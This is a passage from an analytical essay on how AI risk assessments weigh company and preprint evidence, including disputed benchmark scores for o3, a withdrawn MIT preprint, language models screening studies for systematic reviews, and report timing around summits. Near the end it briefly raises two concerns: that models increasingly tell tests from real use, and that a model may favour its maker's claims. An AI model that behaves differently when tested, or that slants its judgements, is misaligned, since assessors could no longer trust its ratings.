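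Dependence on AI companies varies by subject. Bengio's October 2025 Key Update cites 16 sources on biological risk and marks nine as linked to an AI company. It marks only one of its 11 sources on jobs this way. Developers test for dangerous knowledge before release, when few outsiders can use the model, whereas economists can study employment without a company's help.

### The rules in force

The mark is an asterisk, which appears in the reference list and beside the citation in the text. In the 2026 edition, it identifies "industry-affiliated references", which are "papers that were either published by a for-profit AI company" or those "for which more than half of the authors are affiliated with such a company".

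In that edition, 49 of the first 115 references (43%) have an asterisk. This overstates the share for the whole report because 31 of the 49 come from the table of example systems. Among the 76 references after the table, 18 (24%) have an asterisk. In the October Key Update, 44 of 168 (26%) do. A reasonable estimate for the 2026 edition is therefore about a quarter.

The true share is probably higher, because the marks don't fully match the definition. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, came mainly from Google but has no asterisk. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions has none either. Both appeared at a peer-reviewed conference. The Key Update used a narrower definition that counted authors' affiliations only for preprints, and the 2026 list seems to have kept to it. At least five of the 76 references qualify under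 the new definition but lack a mark, and marking them would raise the share to 30%.

An asterisk shows who wrote a source but not how much to discount it. Bengio and colleagues don't say that marked references need extra checks or can't support a conclusion alone.

The IPCC's rules are stricter about what authors may use. Alongside peer-reviewed work, IPCC (2018) allows reports from governments, industry and research institutions if authors take extra care to check their quality. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and the rules bar blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications altogether. The IPCC loses little from these limits, since journals have already reviewed most of the literature it uses, according to *Peer Review* (2022).

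An AI assessment would lose much more evidence under the same limits. A system card, in which a company describes a new model and its safety tests, would probably count as an industry report. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced its first reasoning model, is a post on the company's website. An IPCC author might have to leave it out as a blog, whereas the 2026 edition cites it with an asterisk. A rule based on publication type can therefore treat two documents from the same company differently, even if the tests behind them are equally good.

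One IPCC rule would suit AI assessments well. Authors who use a source that the public can't get must send a copy to the IPCC's staff, who give it to any reviewer who asks and store it after publication. AI assessors should also keep copies of public web pages, because companies can revise them at any time.

### How much do preprints change?

The best evidence on how much preprints change before journal publication comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021. Journals later published 119 of them, and 55% of the published articles differed from their preprints in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions. The main conclusion changed in only two.

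*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* is less reassuring. It examined 139 studies with more than one version and found that the abstract's conclusion changed in 24% of them. In 21%, the estimated effect changed by at least 10% or the result gained or lost statistical significance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 24% counts any change in the abstract's conclusions, not just changes to the main conclusion. It also includes studies that were not randomised trials, and changes between two versions of the same preprint. Some of the changes reflected new data rather than mistakes, since a third of the changed results came with a change in the number of patients.

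Preprints that never reach a journal are a bigger worry, because there is no final version to compare them with. In the study of trials, 33 of the 152 were still unpublished. If all 33 had the wrong main conclusion, the share of unreliable preprints would be 23% instead of 2%. The true share is probably much closer to 2%, because trials can remain unpublished for many reasons. But an assessor who reads a new preprint doesn't know whether a journal will publish it.

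No comparable study of conclusions seems to exist for machine learning. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* describes the closest one, in which Klein and colleagues measured how similar the wording of preprints was to that of the published papers. The text changed little in their sample, which included preprints from arXiv, the server that hosts most AI papers. That is weak evidence of reliability, because a paper can keep its wording and still be wrong.

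The medical figures may also be too favourable to apply to AI. Researchers normally register a clinical trial and its main outcomes before they start, which gives them less freedom to choose the result they report. Few AI evaluations are registered in this way. Large corrections can happen without peer review, as when METR's new tests raised its figure for GPT-5.

Assessors need to record which version of a preprint they used, because preprints change. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* looked at preprints cited by four leading medical journals. To judge each citation fairly, the researchers had to go back to the version that was online when the citing article appeared.

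### Two scores for o3

The best-known disagreement over a company result concerns o3, a model OpenAI announced after the evidence cutoff of the 2025 AI Safety Report. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which had created the problems, published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, *OpenAI’s o3*, 2025) and found a score of around 10% (Gülen, 2025).

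Several differences could explain the gap:

- **The model.** The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and use in products. All the released versions were smaller than the one it had tested.
- **Computing power.** OpenAI's head of research had linked the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means letting the model work on each problem for much longer.
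- **The software around the model.** Epoch AI thought that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold.
- **The problems.** OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the later set contains the earlier one. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 extra problems, it would have scored 16% on the larger set.

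OpenAI's figure was therefore not necessarily false. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. But the higher score got the attention, and it came from a model and settings that customers could not use. The chart in Bengio's note at the front of the 2025 edition included FrontierMath. Its caption about scaffolding and computing power was about as much warning as anyone could have given that January.

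The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

A score is also hard to compare with others if it leaves out the number of runs and the tools the model could use. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. ChatGPT Agent reached 49% in 16 runs and solved 14 problems that no other model did, probably because it was the only one that could search the web.

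Epoch AI also had a financial tie to OpenAI. It explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to all the questions and answers except a set held back for testing. Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated this clearly enough. It remained free to publish its own evaluations, and published one result that embarrassed its funder. Still, the asterisk would not alert readers to this relationship, because it depends only on who wrote a source.

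The ARC Prize Foundation's explanation appeared in a post on X, so the IPCC's ban on social media would have excluded it. Yet the foundation had tested the early model itself and was one of very few organisations that could know the released version was different.

### Two scores for software engineering

The October Key Update took its figure of "over 60%" on SWE-bench Verified from Epoch AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced higher scores in August 2025, 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 74.9% for GPT-5.

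Both kinds of figure are useful. An outside group that runs every model with similar software can show how models compare and how fast they improve, while a developer that adapts the software to its own model shows what the model can do in expert hands. "Over 60%" is consistent with 75%, but few readers would guess that the best reported score was so much higher. The Key Update could have given both numbers and named the software, the models and the dates in one extra sentence.

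Independent testing also can't fix a flawed test. The Key Update cites an analysis in which up to 35% of models' output matched SWE-bench Verified word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. This suggests that the models had seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate Epoch AI's scores as well as the developers'. On another test, designed to reduce this problem, the best model, working without outside tools, solved 53% of the medium-difficulty tasks and none of the hard ones. The warning about memorised answers comes from a source marked with an asterisk, which shows that industry researchers also publish results that make AI look worse.

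### The MIT preprint

The third case involved no obvious company interest. In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper reported that scientists at a large, unnamed American company had discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research.

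By then, both the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, had referred to the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. The Research Service's report came out on 27 March and the bank's on 1 April. MIT was already reviewing the paper, having begun in early February after the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor raised concerns. The review was confidential, so the two institutions had no way of knowing about it.

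The 2025 AI Safety Report may also have relied on the MIT preprint. In the chapter on jobs, Bengio mentions "recently observed large productivity impacts of narrow AI systems on scientific discovery". This description fits the preprint but could refer to another study. The report used the finding only to suggest that general-purpose AI might bring similar gains, so removing it would not change the chapter's main conclusions.

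Correcting the record was slow. MIT understood that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, so it told the student to do so. When he didn't, MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which had received the paper for review. Peer review might have exposed the problem, but referees can rarely inspect a company's private data, and the paper had already impressed leading economists.

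Assessors need a way to correct an assessment that cites a paper that is later withdrawn. The IPCC has a detailed procedure for errors, but it covers only those that authors could have avoided with the information available at the time, and it excludes changes based on information that appeared after the cutoff. Read literally, the procedure could leave a fabricated study in place if nobody had reason to doubt it when the authors cited it. Assessors of AI evidence could adopt a simple rule that when a source is withdrawn, they add a note to every claim that depended on it. They would also have to recheck their references after publication, which software can do with little effort.

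### Grading a result

Assessors can ask four questions, based on the asterisk, the IPCC's duty to check each source and Epoch AI's explanation of the o3 gap. The table applies these questions to the three cases.

| | OpenAI's 25% for o3 | Epoch AI's 10% for o3 | Epoch AI on SWE-bench Verified | The MIT preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | The developer | An outside group, with problems the developer had funded | An outside group | The author alone |
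| Is the method public? | In part | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, but not the data |
| Can others repeat it? | No | Only with access to private problems | Yes | No |
| Does it have a date and version? | A date, but the model then changed | Both | Both | A date |

Combining the answers into a single score would be a mistake. The MIT preprint passes a test for conflicts of interest but was the least reliable of the four, mainly because nobody else could check its data. Keeping FrontierMath's questions private also makes the test harder to repeat, but it stops models from memorising the answers.

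The grade should determine how an assessment uses a result. If outsiders have repeated a test, assessors can state the finding directly. If only the developer could have run the test, assessors can report the result as the developer's claim, with the date, model and settings, and avoid basing a high-confidence conclusion on it alone. If nobody can examine the data, even an impressive result is only a reason to look for better evidence.

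### When company results deserve more weight

Discounting every company result would introduce a bias of its own. OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath about four months before Epoch AI published a test of the released model. The figure was a good guide to what later models would do, although it was a poor guide to the released one. Within a year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 29% of FrontierMath in a single run, according to Epoch AI. Assessors who had dismissed the 25% as marketing would have been less prepared for this than those who took it as a sign of what more computing power could do.

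Companies are also sometimes the only source of evidence. They can see how customers use their models, so much of the evidence that state hackers use AI comes from the companies' own reports. The UN panel relied heavily on OpenAI's account of its security breach for the same reason. Outside evidence can support parts of these accounts, as Europol's separate report on the spread of language models made for criminals does. But assessors who waited for full independent confirmation would often have nothing to report.

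A company's incentives are some guide to which of its claims to doubt. A high test score helps to sell a model, and a reassuring safety result helps to avoid regulation, so both need outside checks. An admission of risk is usually more credible, especially when the company loses something by making it. OpenAI and Anthropic in effect made such an admission in 2025 when they added extra safeguards to their models. Admitting risk can also be advertising, since it implies that the model is powerful, but these safeguards were expensive to build and may have put off some customers.

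The choice between a company's score and an independent one should also depend on the question. An official who wants to know what an ordinary user can do with a model should rely mainly on tests of the released version with standard software. For judging what a well-funded attacker might do, the developer's higher score may be more useful, because an attacker can also pay for more computing power and build better software around the model. Choosing the lower score out of caution would lead the official to underestimate the danger in this case.

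## Can language models speed up an assessment without making it worse?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do some of the slowest work in a systematic review at least as accurately as trained people. They do best at picking out relevant studies and copying data from them. Researchers have tested them much less on searching, writing and checking citations. Faster reading also does little to shorten the months people spend reviewing and agreeing on a draft.

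Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reported that an early system called otto-SR had reproduced and updated an entire issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in all, in two days. Cao estimated that the same work would take one person about 12 years. According to the UBC Wiki, otto-SR used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extracting data.

| Task | Sample | otto-SR | People | Source of the reference answers |
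|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity | The original reviews' final decisions |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy | The original reviews' data, after a blinded check |
| Assessing bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement of 0.74 to 0.98 | Not compared | The original reviews' ratings, after a blinded check |

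Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies that a screener correctly rejects. The people were graduate-level researchers, working in pairs.

The two days probably cover only computing time. According to a revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, two people reviewed every discrepancy. The abstract no longer includes the two-day figure, but Cao repeated it at a conference in May 2026 and called the system's performance "superhuman".

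### Search and screening

Most tests start after the search, with a list of records that somebody else has found. The IPCC's *EDKS MA background material* (2026), written for a workshop on assessment methods, lists finding related papers across languages and terminology as a possible use of AI, but gives no measure of how well it works. This is a serious gap, because a screener cannot recover a study that the search missed. In the analysis of medical reviews described earlier, searches of MEDLINE found 73% of the relevant articles. A screener with otto-SR's sensitivity of 96.7% would keep 71% of all the relevant articles (0.73 × 0.967).

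Fast screening can improve the search indirectly. Teams keep their searches narrow partly because people have to read everything that comes back. If a model does the first reading, a team can search more databases and websites and accept thousands of extra irrelevant records. For AI, where so much of the evidence is outside journals, the wider search may be more useful than the time saved.

Out of 40 relevant studies, otto-SR would miss about one during screening, while people who find 81.7% of them would miss about seven. That comparison may underestimate people. Pairs of screeners in the trial by Gartlehner's team found 97.5% of relevant studies, although they judged only abstracts, while otto-SR and the people it was compared with also judged full papers. Cao's researchers were also applying criteria that other people had written, and a team that wrote its own would probably make fewer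 mistakes.

The choice of reference answers also affects the result. If a relevant study was missing from the original review and otto-SR included it, the scoring counted that as an error by otto-SR. The models may also have seen published reviews and their lists of included studies during training, which could have raised the score.

Memorised answers are less of a concern in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, a test from August 2026, because two of its five reviews were still in progress. The researchers ran three models on 11,389 records. At the first stage, Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the relevant studies, depending on the review, and cut the number of records left for people to read by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut that number by up to 99% but found only 77% to 89% of the relevant studies. When Llama 3.1 then read the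 full papers, it kept 93% to 100% of the relevant ones. A review with the worst result at both stages would keep 84% of its relevant studies.

None of those models was among the best available in 2026, so a stronger one might do better. But a newer model may not do better on a different subject. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Llama 4 Scout found 80% of the relevant studies and Llama 3.3 found 67.5%, so out of 40 relevant studies they would miss eight and 13 respectively. The researchers concluded that neither model should exclude studies unless a person checks its decisions. Of these tests, this one is the closest to an AI assessment because the review covered research on AI.

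An assessment team therefore has to test a model on its own question, and a small test is weak evidence of high sensitivity. If a model finds all ten relevant studies in a trial run, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, because a model with that sensitivity would find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10). To rule out a sensitivity below 95% with the same confidence, the model would have to find all the relevant studies in a test containing 59 of them. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5 Pro, but on only 165 articles from a single review. A sample of that size probably contains too few relevant studies to establish high sensitivity, even if a model finds them all.

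### Data extraction and bias

Extracting data from papers can take even longer than screening them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a review of 536 papers on COVID-19 in which data extraction took people most of 2024.

Otto-SR was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for people, but it still made many errors. Each study in the test had about nine data points. If errors were independent, otto-SR would get all nine right in about half of the studies, and people would do so in 13%. A team that uses a model for this job should still check the figures that its conclusions depend on.

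*OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) tested a free extraction tool on a digital health review. The tool's precision (the share of its entries that were right) and recall (the share of the right entries that it found) were both above 0.8. These scores look worse than otto-SR's, but the researchers compared their tool with people's answers. If those people were right about 80% of the time, like the ones in Cao's test, even a perfect tool would agree with them only about 80% of the time. Cao's blinded check of the reference answers reduces this problem.

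According to *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, most earlier tests used a single model, a small dataset or a single run, and several let models grade their own answers. Cao's test used a large sample, and people decided the reference answers, but its abstract reports no repeat runs.

Accuracy scores don't measure whether a language model has left out the context needed to interpret a figure from an AI study. A model could correctly copy "two hours" from a study of coding tasks but omit the 50% success rate, which would make the entry misleading. An extraction form for AI studies needs separate boxes for the success rate, the model tested, the date and the software around that model.

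On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR's bias ratings scored 0.98 against the reference ratings for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. This measure, Gwet's AC2, corrects for chance agreement but stays high when nearly all studies deserve the same rating. If 95 of 100 trials were sound and a system rated all 100 as sound, it would score about 0.95 despite missing every flawed trial. The result for randomised trials is encouraging, but an assessor would want to know how many of the flawed trials otto-SR caught.

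### Synthesis, drafting and citations

In the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. Some of the 50 extra studies were presumably published after the original searches. The median number of studies it wrongly excluded per review was zero, with an upper quartile of 0.25. If the quartile was calculated in the usual way, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three. After two people had checked the data, the pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

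This tests synthesis only in a narrow sense, because a formula pools the data once they are in place. People assessing AI usually have to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other, such as a company's test scores and a survey of workers. Otto-SR's ratings of bias are judgements about quality, and they mostly matched people's, so the IPCC's workshop paper goes too far when it states that AI cannot judge the quality of a study. The paper also states that AI cannot assign a confidence rating, and that incremental improvements will not change either limit. It has better support for the point about confidence ratings, citing research in which general-purpose models tended to be overconfident and specialised ones struggled with the reasoning behind the IPCC's ratings.

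Drafting is riskier than screening because the errors are harder to see. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed in its July report that models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, and that readers often take confident wording as a sign that text is reliable. An invented citation is easier to catch, since a search shows that the paper doesn't exist. A misattributed citation is worse because the paper is real and the link works, so only someone who reads the paper will discover that it doesn't support the sentence.

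People make that kind of mistake too. The summary of the 2026 AI Safety Report, for example, omitted the word "synthetic" from a finding about software flaws. Models may therefore be more useful for checking citations than for writing the text. A model could compare every sentence in a summary with the passage it cites and list the mismatches for an author to examine. Each false alarm would take the author a few minutes. No test from 2026 seems to measure how many such mismatches a model would find in a long assessment, but a team could easily measure this by planting errors in a draft.

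### Shared errors and changing answers

Using several models can help a team find more of the relevant studies if the models make different errors. *CARF* (2026) describes work in which Parmar and colleagues combined predictions from several models to make screening more reliable. If two models each find 90% of relevant studies and a team keeps every paper that either one accepts, the pair will find 99% as long as their errors are independent. If both miss the same papers, the pair will still find only 90%, but the team will be more confident in the result. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share at least some errors, such as rejecting a study because its abstract uses unusual terms.

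A person and a model probably share fewer mistakes than two models do. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues tested GPT-5 alongside two human screeners in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (2026). Adding a model as a third reviewer saves no time, but it could catch a study that both people missed. Catching such a study matters most for claims that AI can't do something.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. If just 1% of decisions changed between runs, a second screening of Cao's 32,357 citations would differ on about 320 of them. According to the IPCC's workshop paper, companies update or withdraw models with little notice, so another team might be unable to repeat a finding a few years later. Assessors can reduce the problem by recording the exact model version, the instructions and every decision. They can also choose an open-weight model and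 keep a copy, though it may be less capable.

A change of model is especially awkward in a living review. If the team's supplier replaces the model in March, different models will have screened the February and April studies, and an apparent change in the evidence could be due to the change of model. Running the new model on the old records as well would show how much the screening had changed.

### What the rules allow

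The main organisations for systematic reviews accept these tools on conditions. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social science), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under this position, review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. People must oversee the tools, and review authors must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement. According to Cochrane, they must also ensure that AI does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

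The four organisations support a more detailed framework, RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), under which developers should also publish enough information for others to judge their tools. Nunn lists separate guidance on building and evaluating tools and on choosing and using them. The organisations' position is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to authors, who could take "oversight" to mean checking every exclusion or glancing at a sample.

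Cochrane has used machine learning to find randomised trials since 2016, but it has warned that many current AI tools fall short on rigour, transparency and replicability. It invited developers to submit tools and received 48 entries, according to slides hosted by the National Academies. Otto-SR was one of nine shortlisted tools and scored seven out of ten for alignment with RAISE, one point below the highest score. Cochrane's specialists ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge first. Cochrane judged the tools on more than accuracy, also considering data protection, copyright and compatibility with Cochrane's software.

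The IPCC is stricter. For its special report on cities, authors may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data, if they document and verify the results. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI on a form, and IPCC staff check all submitted material. For the latest edition of its *Global Environment Outlook*, the UN's environment programme similarly barred authors from pasting in generated text and required prior approval and public disclosure of any use of generative AI.

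A ban on generated text protects the IPCC's credibility with little downside, since authors can write their own summaries. The IPCC would lose much more by banning AI screening. According to the IPCC, researchers now publish about as many climate studies each year as its first four assessments covered in total. Authors who work entirely by hand read the studies they already know about instead of carefully reading them all, so a model that misses 10% of relevant studies could still improve on current practice.

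The AI bodies have been less explicit about their use of AI tools. The UN panel's description of its process mentions a small team that helped with editing and drafting, but no AI tools. It is also unclear whether the International AI Safety Report used them. Both could follow the IPCC and publish a declaration with each report.

### How much time can models save?

The saving depends on how much of an assessment consists of tasks that models can do. If those tasks take a share f of the total time T, and models make them s times faster, the new total is

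T × (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose an assessment takes 12 months, of which search, screening and extraction take four. If these steps became ten times faster, they would take 0.4 months, and the whole assessment would take 8.4. Even if they took no time, the assessment would still take eight months.

| Change to the 12-month assessment | New length |
|---|---|
| The four months of work become ten times faster | 8.4 months |
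| The same, plus a month for people to check the results | 9.4 months |
| The four months disappear | 8.0 months |
| Ten times faster, and three months of revision are cut by half | 6.9 months |

The available figures suggest this example is about right for a systematic review. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* puts screening at 30% to 40% of the total time. The UN panel reported that AI may have cut screening workloads by roughly 60% in some settings. If screening takes 35% of a 12-month review, a cut of that size saves about two and a half months.

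An expert synthesis such as the AI Safety Report would probably gain less from language models, because it doesn't involve screening thousands of records by a fixed method, and planning took about half of the last cycle. Even cutting the 370 days between its first two editions by 30% would have lowered the average age of its evidence only from 240 days to about 185. That assumes the experts were willing to start again sooner, which would take more of their time each year.

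After that, the pace depends on people, though models could help with some of their work. The IPCC's workshop paper suggests using models to sort review comments by subject, which would be useful when a volume draws tens of thousands. A model could group comments that make the same point, send each group to the right author and flag comments that contradict the text. Machine translation could help officials whose first language isn't English start their review earlier. Models could also check a draft for contradictions before reviewers see it. In a single night, a model might well have caught the contradiction in the IPCC's passage on Himalayan glaciers.

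Authors could make an assessment worse by using a language model to save time on answering reviewers' comments. In the glacier case, reviewers raised the problem and the authors failed to deal with it. If a model drafts a polite answer to every comment, a hurried team can approve thousands of answers without reconsidering any of its conclusions. Using a model to sort comments is therefore safer than using it to answer them.

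Agreement between governments is even harder to speed up. The IPCC's dispute over its timetable is about workload and influence rather than how fast people can read. A government endorses a text because its own officials have examined it and accepted the wording. A model can help those officials prepare for the meeting, but they still have to agree to the text themselves.

### Can AI fairly assess evidence about AI?

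AI assessors who use a language model face a conflict of interest that climate scientists don't, because the strongest models come from the companies whose products they are assessing. A model could rate its maker's safety claims too favorably, either because the company deliberately trained it to or because much of its training data on the subject came from the company's own publications.

In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them, without explaining how it corrected for this. If the panel also used a developer's model to choose and summarise that evidence, the same company could influence both the research and how the panel interprets it.

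Models may also lack information about the AI systems that an assessment most needs to cover, because their training data ends at some date. Without access to recent documents, a model may rate a new result as implausible because the result exceeds everything in that data. AI companies and their critics also have reasons to influence an assessment, and could try to do so by writing papers to suit the software. The IPCC's workshop paper asks whether bad actors could manipulate AI screening to promote weak studies or suppress important ones.

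However, human assessors have biases too. Many members of the UN panel have industry ties, and their private reading of a paper leaves no record. A model's bias is easier to test, using an experiment that nobody can run on a committee. Assessors can give the model the same study twice, once with the developer's name and once with a rival's, and see whether its rating changes. They can repeat this over a few hundred studies, compare models from different companies and publish the results.

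The test works best for screening, extraction and ratings of individual studies, where each decision is small and people can check it. It is less convincing for a broad judgement such as whether current AI systems could escape human control. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that rates evidence fairly in a trial might not do so in the assessment itself. There is also no reference answer to compare the model's judgement with, and a government would have little reason to accept reassurance from the kind of system it was worried about.

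## Should assessments be timed to summits?

People who assess AI usually have to finish by a date they didn't choose. The AI Safety Report grew out of a summit, and its team has released each version shortly before a later summit. The UN panel writes for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in the same resolution.

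| Report | Published | Meeting opened | Days to read it | Full working days | Age of the newest evidence at the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 4 | 1 | – |
| 2025 edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 12 | 7 | 67 days |
| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 16 February 2026 | 13 | 8 | About 77 days |
| UN *Preliminary Report* | 1 July 2026 | Geneva, 6 July 2026 | 5 | 2 | At most 39 days |
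| Next UN report | No date yet | New York, May 2027 | – | – | – |

The interval between reports has closely followed the interval between summits. The Seoul and Paris summits opened 265 days apart, and their reports came out 257 days apart. The Paris and New Delhi summits opened 371 days apart, and their reports came out 370 days apart. The hosts' calendars explain these intervals better than the pace of research does.

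For a similar reason, the UN panel will have about ten months instead of a year to prepare its second report. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 79/325* (2025) attaches the 2026 Dialogue to a Geneva summit run by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and the 2027 Dialogue to a science and technology forum in New York. The summit took place in July, and the forum meets in May.

### Working back from the opening day

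If the publication lag is L days and delegates have R days to read a report, its newest evidence is L + R days old when the meeting opens. Each extra day of reading time makes the evidence a day older unless the lag gets shorter. The evidence was newer at Geneva than at Paris or New Delhi because the panel kept both the lag and the reading time short.

The date also left the panel little time to draft the report. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to UN Transcripts. Its figures ran through May, which she said "already feels like a while ago". Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and a journalist at the report's launch asked about a US government hold on the model that had ended the night before.

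The deadline also limited what the report could cover. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that there had clearly never been time for a comprehensive report, according to UN Transcripts. The panel met the deadline with a report it called preliminary, and Bengio described the one due in 2027 as the panel's first annual report.

A panel that reports to a yearly meeting has much less time for review than older scientific panels do. Even IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart to the IPCC, has a three-year cycle, which allows extensive review of drafts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

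A shorter report can serve its readers just as well. Participants at a February meeting of diplomats and experts said that policymakers need clear priorities rather than exhaustive technical detail (United Nations Foundation, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy*, 2026). But a deadline favours the subjects that authors can finish in time, which may not be the ones governments most need.

A meeting date also does not make research finish sooner. The panel could report only the evidence that existed by May, even if a better study was due in August.

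### Attention and a firm deadline

A summit gives an assessment an audience that would be hard to reach otherwise. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the Geneva meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene* lists an hour for the panel on the first morning, just before the ministers' speeches. The United Nations expected over 30 of the panel's 40 members to attend, so delegates could question the people who wrote the report even if they hadn't finished reading it.

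This probably matters most for governments with few AI specialists. They could easily miss a report published on an ordinary day, but not one their own minister was about to discuss. Publishing for a meeting of every member state also gives them all the same text on the same day. By contrast, experts nominated by about 30 countries comment on a full draft of the AI Safety Report months before publication, so some governments may have a better idea of what it will say.

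A fixed date also forces authors to settle their differences. The panel's members had never worked together as a group, and Bengio said they had to agree on a structure quickly when they met in Madrid with less than three months left. Without a settled deadline, disagreements can drag on. The IPCC's governments are still arguing over whether to finish in time for the global stocktake.

Before the UN panel or the Dialogue existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended, for reasons like these, releasing the panel's annual report to coincide with the Dialogue. Diplomats at the February meeting also wanted clear timelines and predictable rounds of consultation.

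However, timing assessments to meetings works only while the meetings continue. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel has a three-year mandate while the Dialogue is due to meet only once more. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the panel's 2028 report will have neither the audience nor the deadline that justified this timing.

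Attention is also easier to count than influence. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion, held two weeks after the Geneva meeting, in which participants disagreed about what the meeting had achieved. Some thought the report had widened the UN's attention from building countries' AI capacity to safety and security. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract. These impressions are anonymous and aren't evidence that any government changed a decision because of the report.

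### Is five days long enough?

One official can read a 90-page report in a day, but using it takes longer because somebody has to brief the minister, consult other ministries and agree on what the delegation will say. The Geneva delegations had two full working days for this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered its executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so a delegation working in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish had to rely on the summary or arrange its own translation.

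At the General Assembly briefing on 19 June, South Korea asked the panel to share the report before the Dialogue, and Pakistan said that early clarity about its scope would help governments prepare. Bengio's account that day suggests the members had already approved the text. If the panel had sent it to governments then, they would have had 17 days to read it instead of five. An advance copy might have leaked, and some governments might have asked for changes, but the panel could have discouraged such requests by making clear that the wording was final.

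The report was also published only five days before the meeting opened, which was too late to influence the agenda, though it could give speakers better facts. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions in the six months before Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. The organisers had also grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes.

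This probably did little harm in Geneva, because governments had almost nothing to decide there. The meeting's main written outcome was a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs. One of them, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said in UN Transcripts' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the summary and the panel's report would be the starting point for the 2027 meeting, where governments are expected to agree on common understandings. Officials therefore have ten months to study the 2026 report before they are asked to agree to much.

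Reading time will matter more in New York. If the panel published six weeks before the meeting and kept its lag to 34 days, the newest evidence would be 76 days old at the opening, about the same as in New Delhi. That is 37 days older than with five days' notice, and at METR's rate since 2023, time horizons would grow by about a fifth in those 37 days. The panel could report any important change in a short dated note, as Bengio did with o3 before Paris. Six weeks' notice would therefore leave the report only slightly less current and give every delegation time to consult at home.

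### What happens between meetings

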